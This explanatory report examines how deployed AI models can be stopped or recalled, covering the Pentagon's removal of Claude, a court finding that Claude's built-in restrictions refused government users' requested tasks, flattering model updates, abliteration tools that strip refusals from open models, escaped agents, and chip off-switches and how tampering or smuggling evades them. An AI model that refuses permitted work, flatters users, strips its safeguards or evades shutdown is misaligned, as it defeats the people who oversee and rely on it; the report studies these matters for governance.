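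The deadline then moved twice, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found from internal memos.

| Date of order | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | 180 days, counted again from the new memo | 29 September |

The orders also moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own instruction, less than a page long, on 21 May. On 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Breaking Defense points out that even listing these uses could be complicated, because software companies subcontract to one another and a user may not be able to tell that an application relies on Claude.

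On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also said Maven, an intelligence system built by Palantir, had moved "months ago". *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a republished BBC report from early October, says that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The removal therefore took about seven months.

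Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management announced on the day of Trump's order that it had blocked Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of that week. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees on 2 March to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives, so it was taking at least part of its inventory after the order to stop. The speed with which these agencies blocked access doesn't show how quickly an organisation can replace a model used in important work.

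Little of the seven months was needed to exchange one model for another. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that the exchange takes minutes on a classified network, while retraining the people who rely on the model takes much longer. In March, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The military was using Claude in the war with Iran, mainly to sift intelligence reports. Any replacement needed security testing before use. Michael later called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic.

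The Pentagon could presumably have turned Claude off in a day if it had been willing to lose the work Claude was doing. Instead, it left Claude in place for months, even though it publicly called it a security risk. Defense One (2026) noted that Hegseth did not explain why. The California court took the government's behaviour, including its continued contract talks with Anthropic, as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. Officials may also have thought that losing Claude abruptly during a war was more dangerous than keeping it. Either way, they treated the lack of a ready substitute as a reason to wait, and a hospital ordered to remove a faulty model could be in the same position.

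The memo of 6 March allowed exceptions only for essential national security work with no workable alternative, and only with a plan to reduce the risk. That rule is sensible for a planned removal, but in an emergency, the systems that qualify for an exception would be the hardest to stop and might be the most dangerous to leave running.

### Why some customers refuse a supplier's stop

A customer may see a remote shutdown capability as a risk if it fears that the supplier will use it. In a memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The Pentagon said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that it would not let a supplier insert itself into the chain of command. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

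Anthropic had no switch of the kind Michael described. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon or its contractor had installed it. Anthropic also couldn't see the military's requests. An installed model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version first. The military version recorded risk scores for requests, but Anthropic couldn't read them and the monitoring software couldn't intervene. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its contractual ban on the two uses.

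On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. By then the government had largely dropped its argument about secret access and instead argued that it did not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models.

A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, in a case about a separate designation under another law. It upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one and treated Anthropic's influence over its models as a security risk. Deutscher (2026), in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban*, quotes the majority's finding that restrictions encoded in Claude had more than once "stopped Claude from performing tasks requested by government users". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which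 was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

These findings conflict less than the results suggest. The California court found that Anthropic can do nothing to the model after delivery. The appeals ruling concerned restrictions that Anthropic builds in beforehand, and a model can keep refusing a request long after its developer has lost access to it. In a mild example from the California record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, found in 2025 that Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem.

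The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the appeal, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage. That argument is sound, since a supplier can make a mistake, go bankrupt, have its credentials stolen or receive a government order. But it doesn't follow that the supplier's restrictions were unreasonable, or that the Pentagon needed to do more than buy from someone else.

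### Installations that the developer cannot reach

Customers who accept AFPI's reasoning have a strong incentive to run models on computers that the developer can't reach. The appeals ruling adds to this incentive, because a developer's influence over a model can now count against it when it seeks defence work. The Fable withdrawal gave foreign companies a similar incentive. Gartner called it the first time a government had blocked access to a live model of this kind, and urged organisations and countries to plan for dependence on foreign suppliers. A bank in Frankfurt with an isolated copy would have kept its service that evening, although the US order might still have barred Anthropic from helping it afterwards.

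Isolating a model protects the customer from an unwanted shutdown, but it also prevents the developer from stopping the model when necessary. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in a model on an isolated military network, it could only warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement. The Pentagon would have to decide whether to act on the warning and, if so, find the affected systems and switch them off. If the customer misused the model, the developer probably wouldn't know.

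The developer is still better placed here than when anyone can download the weights, because it knows who has each isolated copy, has a contract with them, and can telephone them. The customer also controls the computers, so it can add its own way to stop the system after installation. The remaining problem is connecting the two, since the developer may learn of a fault first but only the customer can act on it.

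A contract could help by requiring the developer to report serious faults within a set time, and the customer to name someone who can stop the model at any hour and to rehearse a shutdown. The customer could refuse to act on a warning but would have to record its reasons, which a regulator could review if the customer were a hospital or power company. The developer and customer could add these terms to an existing contract without changing the model.

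A developer might prefer to lease its copies. The Pentagon would object to a lease for the same reason as a remote switch, because Anthropic could disable a model during an operation by declining to renew. Buyers with enough bargaining power will probably insist on copies that don't expire. Isolating a copy wouldn't remove all the supplier influence they dislike, because the restrictions in the appeals ruling come from the model's training. To avoid those restrictions, a buyer needs a say in how the developer trains the model, or a second supplier whose model it has already tested.

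## Recalling open-weight models after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, share them and run them offline, and the developer may never learn who has them. Developers lose control of a model at that point, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. They can still try to recall it with the help of the companies that distribute and run it, but they can reach only some of the copies.

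### What a download contains

An open-weight model is a set of files. The weights, which are numbers, take up almost all of the space, and a few small files describe how the weights fit together and how to break text into pieces the model can process. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3, a download of 1.56 terabytes, according to the newsletter Interconnected. To run K3, a user loads the files with inference software, which is also free to download and change. The model then runs on the user's computers without contacting Moonshot.

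A developer could include a program that checks the developer's servers for permission each time the model starts. But a user could delete that program or load the weights with different software, because the model can produce answers without the check.

Safety training is harder to remove because it is in the weights, but people routinely remove it. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes 2024 research in which Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request. Removing that part made models much more willing to answer. Public tools such as Heretic now strip out these safeguards, a process called abliteration. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as modified this way.

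### Four ways to attempt a recall

Download sites and hosting companies can both help a developer with a recall. Download sites, such as Hugging Face, distribute a model's files. Hosting companies load the files onto their own servers and sell access to the model, so their customers never download it.

| Measure | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the official copy | People who haven't downloaded the model yet and look only there | Existing downloads, re-uploaded copies and modified versions |
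| Withdraw the licence | Companies that obey licences, if the licence allows withdrawal | Anyone who ignores the licence or can't be identified |
| Ask hosting companies to stop running the model | Customers who use it through those companies | People who run it on their own or rented computers |
| Release a safer successor | Users who choose to switch | Users who prefer the old model, including those misusing it |

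Withdrawing a model's licence would in principle apply to every copy, but many open licences are permanent. In julien-c's *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face discussion about the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, a user quoted the model's licence, which was "perpetual" and "irrevocable" and let people distribute modified versions. Even if a developer can end a licence, it has to find the people who keep using the model and take them to court. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied its shutdown requirement only to copies under the developer's control.

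A successor model replaces the old one only for users who choose to install it. If the successor is safer because it refuses more requests, the people whose requests it refuses have a good reason to keep the old model.

### What happened when companies tried

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a language model, and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. The team admitted in a post, reproduced by Android Authority, that it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. Before the deletion, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and reuploaded it to both sites.

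The hosting company OctoAI had also deployed WizardLM-2, and its post about the withdrawal still invited readers to try the model. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the open model Microsoft had started from, so someone searching for "WizardLM" might not have found it. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers lost access. Microsoft deleted its official copy of WizardLM-2 about as quickly, but anyone who wanted the model could still get it.

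Runway, a New York company, published Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. Stability AI, which had donated computing power for its training, asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property, and then withdrew the request. Stanford researchers later identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and found that a database used to train it contained links to images of child sexual abuse. The official copy disappeared almost two years after the model's release.

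Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway's explanation that this was a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that nobody was actively maintaining. Concern about abuse may also have been a reason, since a Berkeley researcher had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still available.

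The removal had little effect on availability. Nine days later, a community account on the same site, Hugging Face, had a copy. In November 2025 that copy's page showed 2.36 million downloads, although Stability AI had released several newer versions by then. The copy survived partly because Hugging Face kept hosting it. The site could have deleted the page, which would at least have made the model harder for casual users to find.

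Microsoft tried again in 2025 with VibeVoice-TTS, a model that turns text into as much as 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. On 5 September, 11 days after the release, the company announced that people were using the model in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. The project's page, *VibeVoice* (2025), records that Microsoft removed the code. Users had already made a backup, and someone re-uploaded the larger version's weights. In 2026 Microsoft's page still linked to the smaller version's weights, with only the online demonstration disabled.

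Microsoft also released a successor that December. To reduce the risk of deepfakes, Microsoft (2025) supplied the new model's voices in a fixed format and told users who wanted customised voices to contact the team. This restriction is sensible, but a fraudster who wants to imitate someone's voice can keep using the old model.

Download sites have also removed models that other people made. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its creator marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that the creator still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 on the site in November. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for either. The company did not explain why it had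 removed one model and left others.

A download site can also make copying more likely by announcing a removal in advance. Notice helps customers prepare for the retirement of a hosted model, but before a recall it gives people time to make copies. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image-generating models, announced that it would ban models designed to recreate real people's likenesses, and gave uploaders a short time before removal. Users organised to save the models, and 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

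Recalls have a poor record partly because download sites did less than they could have in these cases. A site can compute a fingerprint of each file in a recalled model and automatically reject exact copies. Someone could avoid the block by changing the file slightly, but many users wouldn't bother. Alan Woodward, a security expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but still sees a risk in offering models without safeguards to everyone.

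### How far one family of models has spread

Alibaba's Qwen, the most downloaded family of open-weight models, shows how many copies a recall might have to deal with. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compares Alibaba's figures with those in an August 2026 report from Hugging Face.

| Measure | Hugging Face | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 2,045 million in 2026 | More than 3 billion |
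| Derivatives | 151,448 | More than 300,000 |

Alibaba's download figure covers the previous six months, according to Fortune (2026). Neither figure measures how many people have a copy, because one company's servers may download the same model hundreds of times, and people may copy a single download to hundreds of computers.

Deleting the official Qwen files would leave in place all the derivatives, which are models people have made from Qwen, for instance by training it further or compressing it. A fault in the original weights could persist in many of them. Hugging Face's report, as quoted by Constellation Research, found that people added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, they would add about 1,000 in the five days OpenAI took to release, notice and undo its flattering GPT-4o update.

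Most derivatives probably have few users. About half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads, according to Hugging Face (2026). If Qwen's derivatives follow the same pattern, removing a few hundred popular pages could prevent a large share of new downloads, but it would not affect the copies people already have.

### Stopping the largest models at their hosts

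Most people who use the largest open-weight models probably don't download them, because running them is expensive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. One of the smallest practical setups uses eight Nvidia B300 chips, with about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. For a commercial service, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to Northflank, a company that sells computing services. Outlook Business cites analysts who expect few users to run K3 on their own computers and describes the big cloud providers as Moonshot's main route to business customers.

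If those analysts are right, someone who wanted to stop most use of K3 could start with a few companies. Willison (2026) counted seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, on the day the weights came out.

Moonshot also has contractual leverage over the large hosts. K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any twelve months. According to Interconnected, that threshold is low enough to cover almost every cloud platform that resells models. Moonshot has been seeking a share of the hosts' revenue, but the same agreements could require hosts to stop serving K3 within an hour of a request. It is unclear whether any of them do. Chinasoft International has not disclosed the terms of its revenue-sharing agreement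 with Moonshot.

A host can also stop one customer without affecting the others. The data company Databricks reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to Kimi models immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach of its terms.

A government could pressure the hosts if the developer refused to act. The Trump administration was reportedly considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In a September article there, Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. However, a US order would not directly bind hosts in other countries, and customers could switch to those hosts.

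This approach should work well against ordinary commercial use. A retailer that pays a host to run K3 is unlikely to spend heavily on chips to keep its customer-service chatbot. A ransomware gang has more reason to run the model itself, and could do so by renting eight suitable chips and loading the weights onto them. The recommended 64 chips are for a service with many simultaneous customers. The company renting out the chips might not know which model was running on them.

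### Smaller, compressed and distilled models

The gang might also manage with cheaper equipment. K3 contains 896 "experts", sections of the model that specialise during training, but uses only 16 of them for each piece of text. The rest can stay in ordinary computer memory, which costs much less than memory on AI chips. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user's post on Hugging Face, proposes running K3 this way on previous-generation business servers. The answers would arrive more slowly, but that might not matter to someone searching for security holes overnight.

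Compression reduces the cost further by storing each parameter with fewer binary digits, or bits, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate. *Kimi K2.5*, by quochuydev, lists a version of that earlier Moonshot model at about 247 gigabytes, compared with 1.09 terabytes for the full one. K3 can't be compressed as much because Moonshot already stores most of its weights in a four-bit format. At 1.8 bits per parameter, the level used for the small version of K2.5, K3 would still take up about 630 gigabytes, which is too much for a laptop but feasible for a small company.

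Many useful models are small enough to run on a personal computer. The largest Chinese open models of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, according to it-daily's *Dominance in open-source AI*, while the largest American ones had fewer than 130 billion in most months. At four bits per parameter, a 130-billion-parameter model needs about 65 gigabytes of memory, which a well-equipped desktop computer has. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs in 16 gigabytes, according to LM Studio, a program for running models at home. Someone who already has that model on a laptop could keep using it even if hosts stopped offering it.

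A recalled model's abilities can also pass to other models through *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. Moonshot did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. Fable had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when K3 debuted on 16 July, so distillation from Fable probably explains only part of K3's ability, even if the accusation is true. Distillation also works on open models, so someone could train a small model on K3's answers, and that model would keep running after every host had dropped K3.

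Stopping a very large model at its hosts can therefore end most of its use while leaving some of the most dangerous use in place. This works best in the first days after release, before people have compressed the model, distilled it or found cheap ways to run it.

### Changes to make before publishing the weights

To make model weights harder to misuse, researchers have proposed training models so that further training cannot easily unlock dangerous abilities. During development, the developer repeatedly retrains a copy of the model on harmful material, as an attacker would, measures how quickly the copy improves, and adjusts the original to make the next attempt less successful. This is difficult because the developer has to anticipate methods that attackers will invent later, and an attacker with the weights can keep trying for years.

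The evidence on current models is discouraging. In September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and found that it could develop working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once researchers had removed its safeguards. These results show what training a model to resist tampering would have to prevent, but GLM-5.3 probably had only ordinary safety training, in which case they don't show how well such training would work.

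Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate the readiness of proposed controls as high, medium or low, with low given to technologies that lack even a working prototype. They cite two research efforts from 2024 on models that resist retraining, but rate the approach low. They also give a low rating to models that can run only on specific hardware.

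The developer of a hardware-locked model could publish encrypted weights and release the key only to approved chips, which would decrypt the weights inside a protected area that the chip's owner can't read. If the chips also needed a new key every month, the developer could stop the model by refusing to send one. But anyone who extracted the decrypted weights from a single chip could publish them, and others could then run the model without an approved chip or a key.

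The lock would also remove much of what people want from open weights, because users couldn't freely inspect or modify the model and would depend on the developer for keys. A locked model is more like a hosted model that runs on the customer's premises than an open-weight one.

Neither fix can help with a model that is already public. Moonshot could train a more resistant K4 or encrypt a new edition of K3, but people who downloaded K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights in July would still have them.

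Staged release needs no new technology. A developer first offers the model only through its own service, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later if it finds no serious problem. Barnett and colleagues give their highest readiness grade both to limiting the release of risky open models and to giving a restricted group controlled access. Moonshot did something like this with K3, offering it only on its own platform for 11 days before publishing the weights. During that time, Moonshot could have withdrawn K3 as easily as Anthropic withdrew Fable.

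Eleven days can be enough to find some faults. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards within two days, and OpenAI noticed in about three days that its GPT-4o update was flattering users. Microsoft noticed the misuse of VibeVoice within eleven days, so a hosted trial might have revealed it before the weights were public. But users of a hosted model can't edit its weights to remove the safeguards. The developer or outside testers have to do that during the trial, because somebody will do it soon after the weights are published.

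The waiting period helps only if the developer is willing to cancel the release. When Moonshot introduced K3, it promised to publish the weights, which would have made canceling awkward. Everyone who has the weights also has to agree to wait. When Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stability AI was so surprised that it initially called the model a leak.

### Why some users want a model that nobody can recall

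For many users, one of the main attractions of a downloaded model is that the developer can't switch it off. A company running K3 on its own computers could keep using it through a dispute between Moonshot and Beijing like the one in which Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who mourned the model could, in principle, have kept it.

Open weights can also help with security. When Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, it could keep the stolen credentials and attack records on its own machines.

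Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other technology companies and organisations signed a letter warning the US government against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Some of them have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Microsoft and Meta publish their own, but their case doesn't depend on that interest. An article in Tech Policy Press agrees that open models promote competition and are easier for businesses to adapt to specialised uses. It calls banning them a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. That seems right, and developers have to do most of this work before publication, because afterwards they can improve only the next model.

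Someone who runs an open model can still switch off their own copy, as the Pentagon can with its installed copies of Claude. But a hospital that simply downloads K3 has no supplier with a duty to warn it about a dangerous fault, so it has to follow security notices itself and decide in advance who will switch the model off.

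## Stopping AI through data centres, cloud accounts and chips

A ransomware gang that runs Kimi K3 on rented chips needs nothing from Moonshot, the model's developer, so Moonshot can't stop it. But the companies that supply the gang's chips, electricity and network connection can cut it off. They could also cut off a developer that refused to stop its own model. However, a company that rents out chips usually doesn't know what its customers are running, and the equipment it would have to switch off often serves other people too.

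### From one chip to a whole data centre

Feldgoise and colleagues sort the possible ways to stop an AI system into levels, from the networks and software it uses down to chips and buildings. Each level has narrow and broad options. For example, a network operator can block one IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet) or cut the links between many addresses. A data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

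Broader stops cause more collateral damage. If the gang's chips are in a building that also runs a hospital's booking system, shutting down the building stops both. Feldgoise and colleagues think a broad stop may still be justified if an agent has escaped without its operator noticing. Stopping it could take several measures at once, carried out by companies that have never worked together. Officials therefore need to know who controls each stop, how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Verifying is hardest because a host can confirm that the gang's eight chips are idle but not that the gang has no others.

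### How a cloud host finds and stops one customer

If one of the gang's victims complains, the host can trace the attack to an account:

1. The victim's security staff find the IP address the attack came from, and public registries show which host it belongs to.
2. The host looks up which customer was using that address at the time.
3. It searches its records for other machines on the account, and for other accounts with the same payment details.
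4. It suspends the accounts, shuts down their machines and keeps copies of the disks for investigators.

Hosts already suspend accounts routinely. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses twenty ways to govern AI through hardware and puts both account suspension and billing records in the most mature category, "currently deployable". Billing records show the type of chips a customer rented, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they used, but not which model was running.

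Without a complaint, the host would have to recognise suspicious work from the outside. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, across ten kinds of model, from signals such as power use, network traffic and memory activity. At that rate, a host with 10,000 jobs would misjudge about 500, which is too many to suspend automatically. Nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work. The software also detects training, but the gang is only running a finished model, which could look much the same from the outside as a retailer's customer-service chatbot.

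The gang can also run copies of K3 with several hosts in different countries. Each host sees only its own customer, and suspending one account leaves the other copies running. Hosts could check customers' identities as banks do, including who owns the company and why it wants the chips. Ansari considers this straightforward for a single host but difficult to coordinate between hosts. The check fails if the gang uses a stolen account, because the records lead to the person it was stolen from. Suspending that account still stops the copy running on it, but it also interrupts the owner's business, and the gang can move to another stolen account. Hosts cannot shut down machines that the gang owns.

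Hosts have recently had more reason to find out who their largest customers are. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres abroad need a licence to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, now wants customer lists from "neoclouds" before it allocates chips to them. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips to rent out. Neither measure is aimed at small customers, and eight chips are far below the rule's limit.

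### Cutting the network or the power

When a hosting company can't tell which customer is responsible, or won't act, someone can disconnect the whole data centre. Cutting the network stops an attack from reaching its victims and leaves the machines on, so investigators can copy what is in memory. However, programs inside the data centre keep running. Cutting the power stops them too, but erases any data held only in memory. It also requires shutting off the batteries and generators that keep data centres running when the grid fails.

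Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe unless governments can halt its development. They think shutting down an AI system is technically relatively straightforward if it runs only in data centres, though finding it may be harder. An IP address could lead investigators to a few data centres, but tracking down every copy might be effectively impossible if copies are running on personal computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines).

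For that situation, Barnett and colleagues list measures for further research, such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, and using cyberweapons. They don't know whether any of these would work. A blackout would stop hospitals and water pumps in the area, while laptops would keep running on their batteries for hours.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "Off Switch" to mean all the technical, legal and institutional arrangements needed to halt AI on demand. The technical parts are at very different stages.

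| Measure | Readiness according to Barnett and colleagues (2025) | Feasibility according to Ansari (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | High | Currently deployable |
| Identifying workloads from outside measurements | High | Currently deployable if customers cooperate; near-term if they don't |
| Checking a chip's location remotely | Low, using hardware features | Near-term with software; needs research for tamper-resistant hardware |
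| Chips that enforce limits themselves | Low | Needs research and development |

The first two measures need either a cooperative data-centre operator or a government that can send inspectors. A chip that enforced its own limits would work even if the operator refused to cooperate and kept inspectors out, but no such chip is ready.

### How a chip could refuse to run

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, set out the best-known proposal for such a chip. Every high-performance AI chip for data centres would contain a security module. The module would check that the chip had a current operating licence and up-to-date firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages it. The chip would not run without both. The report focused mainly on enforcing export controls. According to the report, much of the technology was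 already in use, for example to block unauthorised apps on iPhones.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a more detailed design. Instead of one module, the chip has thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each responsible for a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or passing data along. Each block works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a long random number.
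2. The chip's owner sends the number to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that number, and sends the licence back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. It rejects an old or copied licence, because the number doesn't match.
5. A valid licence adds to the allowance, and each operation the block permits uses up one unit.
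6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work, and the chip can't compute correctly.

The authoriser stops a chip by declining to sign the next licence. This matters for smuggled chips, which may be offline in an unknown place where no "off" signal could reach them. The chip stores only the public key, so a thief can't forge licences by taking it apart. To keep using the chip without a licence, the thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip.

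How quickly a chip stops depends on how long its licence lasts. Petrie suggests a period of days, so that a network fault doesn't shut down legitimate users. With a seven-day licence, the last chip could keep running for a week after the authoriser stopped signing. The actions that Hugging Face recovered from OpenAI's agents in July lasted less than five days. An expiring licence is therefore better suited to stolen chips, or to a company that defies an order for weeks, than to an attack in progress. Its expiry would also stop everything on the chip, although Petrie suggests that later versions could authorise particular models or tasks.

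Anyone who stole the authoriser's private key could sign unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends secure backups, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must cooperate to sign. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many countries would not accept chips that a foreign authority could turn off. The Pentagon had the same worry about Anthropic, a US supplier.

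### What firmware can add to chips already sold

A manufacturer can write new firmware for a finished chip, but can't add security circuits to it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an update that would make an existing chip count its clock cycles and halt when it had used the number its licence allowed. The chip must already be able to reject unauthorised firmware, block a return to older versions, and keep a record that its owner can't easily alter. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 can do all three. Petrie estimated that a robust version of the update would take about six months to develop and, in the best case, could reach chips already in use within twelve months.

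The owner would have to install the firmware update. A smuggler has no reason to do so, and can keep the old firmware indefinitely. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. These conditions would work on a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but not on someone who bought smuggled ones.

An old chip's memory may also limit how quickly its licences can expire. One way to prevent reuse is to mark each licence as used in permanent memory, where the chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If it has 100 and each licence uses one, each licence must last about 18 days for the chip to run for five years (5 × 365 ÷ 100). The chip could instead request fresh authorisation whenever it starts up or its licence runs out, which avoids the memory problem but makes the system more complex.

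| | Firmware update | New silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it can reach | Chips already sold, if their owners install it | Only chips made to the new design |
| Resistance to physical tampering | Limited | Much greater, if thousands of blocks work as intended |
| Estimated time to develop | About 6 months | 18 months to 4 years |

Petrie thinks physical attacks on the firmware version would be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. That difficulty would hinder a company training a large model in secret, but a gang that owned its machines might need to tamper with only eight chips. The estimate for new silicon comes from CNAS and assumes serious effort by leading chip companies. Both estimates date from 2024, and in April 2026 Ansari still placed off-switches in a category for technologies without working prototypes.

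Nvidia is already retrofitting a less ambitious control, which tracks where chips are but doesn't turn them off. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software to help detect smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and signal delays to estimate whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. If the neoclouds comply, that will support Petrie's idea that a manufacturer can get new controls onto its customers' machines by making them a condition of business.

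### How long it would take to replace the chips

Suppose that from a certain day every new AI chip has an off-switch in its silicon. Petrie's calculations assume that a chip stays in service for five years, and Petrie also cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that growth continues, the chips without off-switches account for at most this share of computing power after *m* months:

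share of old chips = 2^(−*m*/10)

The table compares this with a world in which the total stays constant and owners replace a fifth of it each year.

| Months after the first chips with off-switches | Old chips' share if computing power doubles every 10 months | Old chips' share if it stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 83% |
| 20 | 25% | 67% |
| 30 | 13% | 50% |
| 40 | 6% | 33% |
| 60 | 0%, as the last old chips retire | 0% |

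If growth continues, chips with off-switches would provide 90% of computing power about 33 months after development. CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, so the total is roughly four to seven years. If development started in January 2027, these chips would reach 90% between spring 2031 and autumn 2033, and the last old chips would go out of use between mid-2033 and the start of 2036. Ansari cites an estimate that sufficiently widespread deployment would take four years after development, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

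Fast growth shortens the time needed to replace existing chips, but it also means that companies buy more chips without an off-switch while engineers develop one. At the same rate of growth, the computing power of chips without an off-switch would be about 3.5 times today's after 18 months and 28 times after four years. Growth may well slow before then, but Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts of even faster growth, with AI computing power increasing tenfold in two years.

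Even when old chips provide only 6% of computing power, most of them may still be running, and the gang needs only eight. The calculation assumes that chips stay in service for five years, but some owners will keep theirs longer, like the enthusiasts who propose running K3 on previous-generation servers. It also assumes that every manufacturer takes part. CNAS argued that only a few allied countries would need to agree, because they contain the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips. Ansari warns that this advantage may not last as long as the development and deployment would take.

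### Tracking chips by law

Congress is closer to requiring companies to track chips than to requiring off-switches. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as introduced would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. It would therefore not cover chips that had already left the country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that the mechanism could be inspections of data centres, statements from the companies that own the chips, or signals from the chips themselves.

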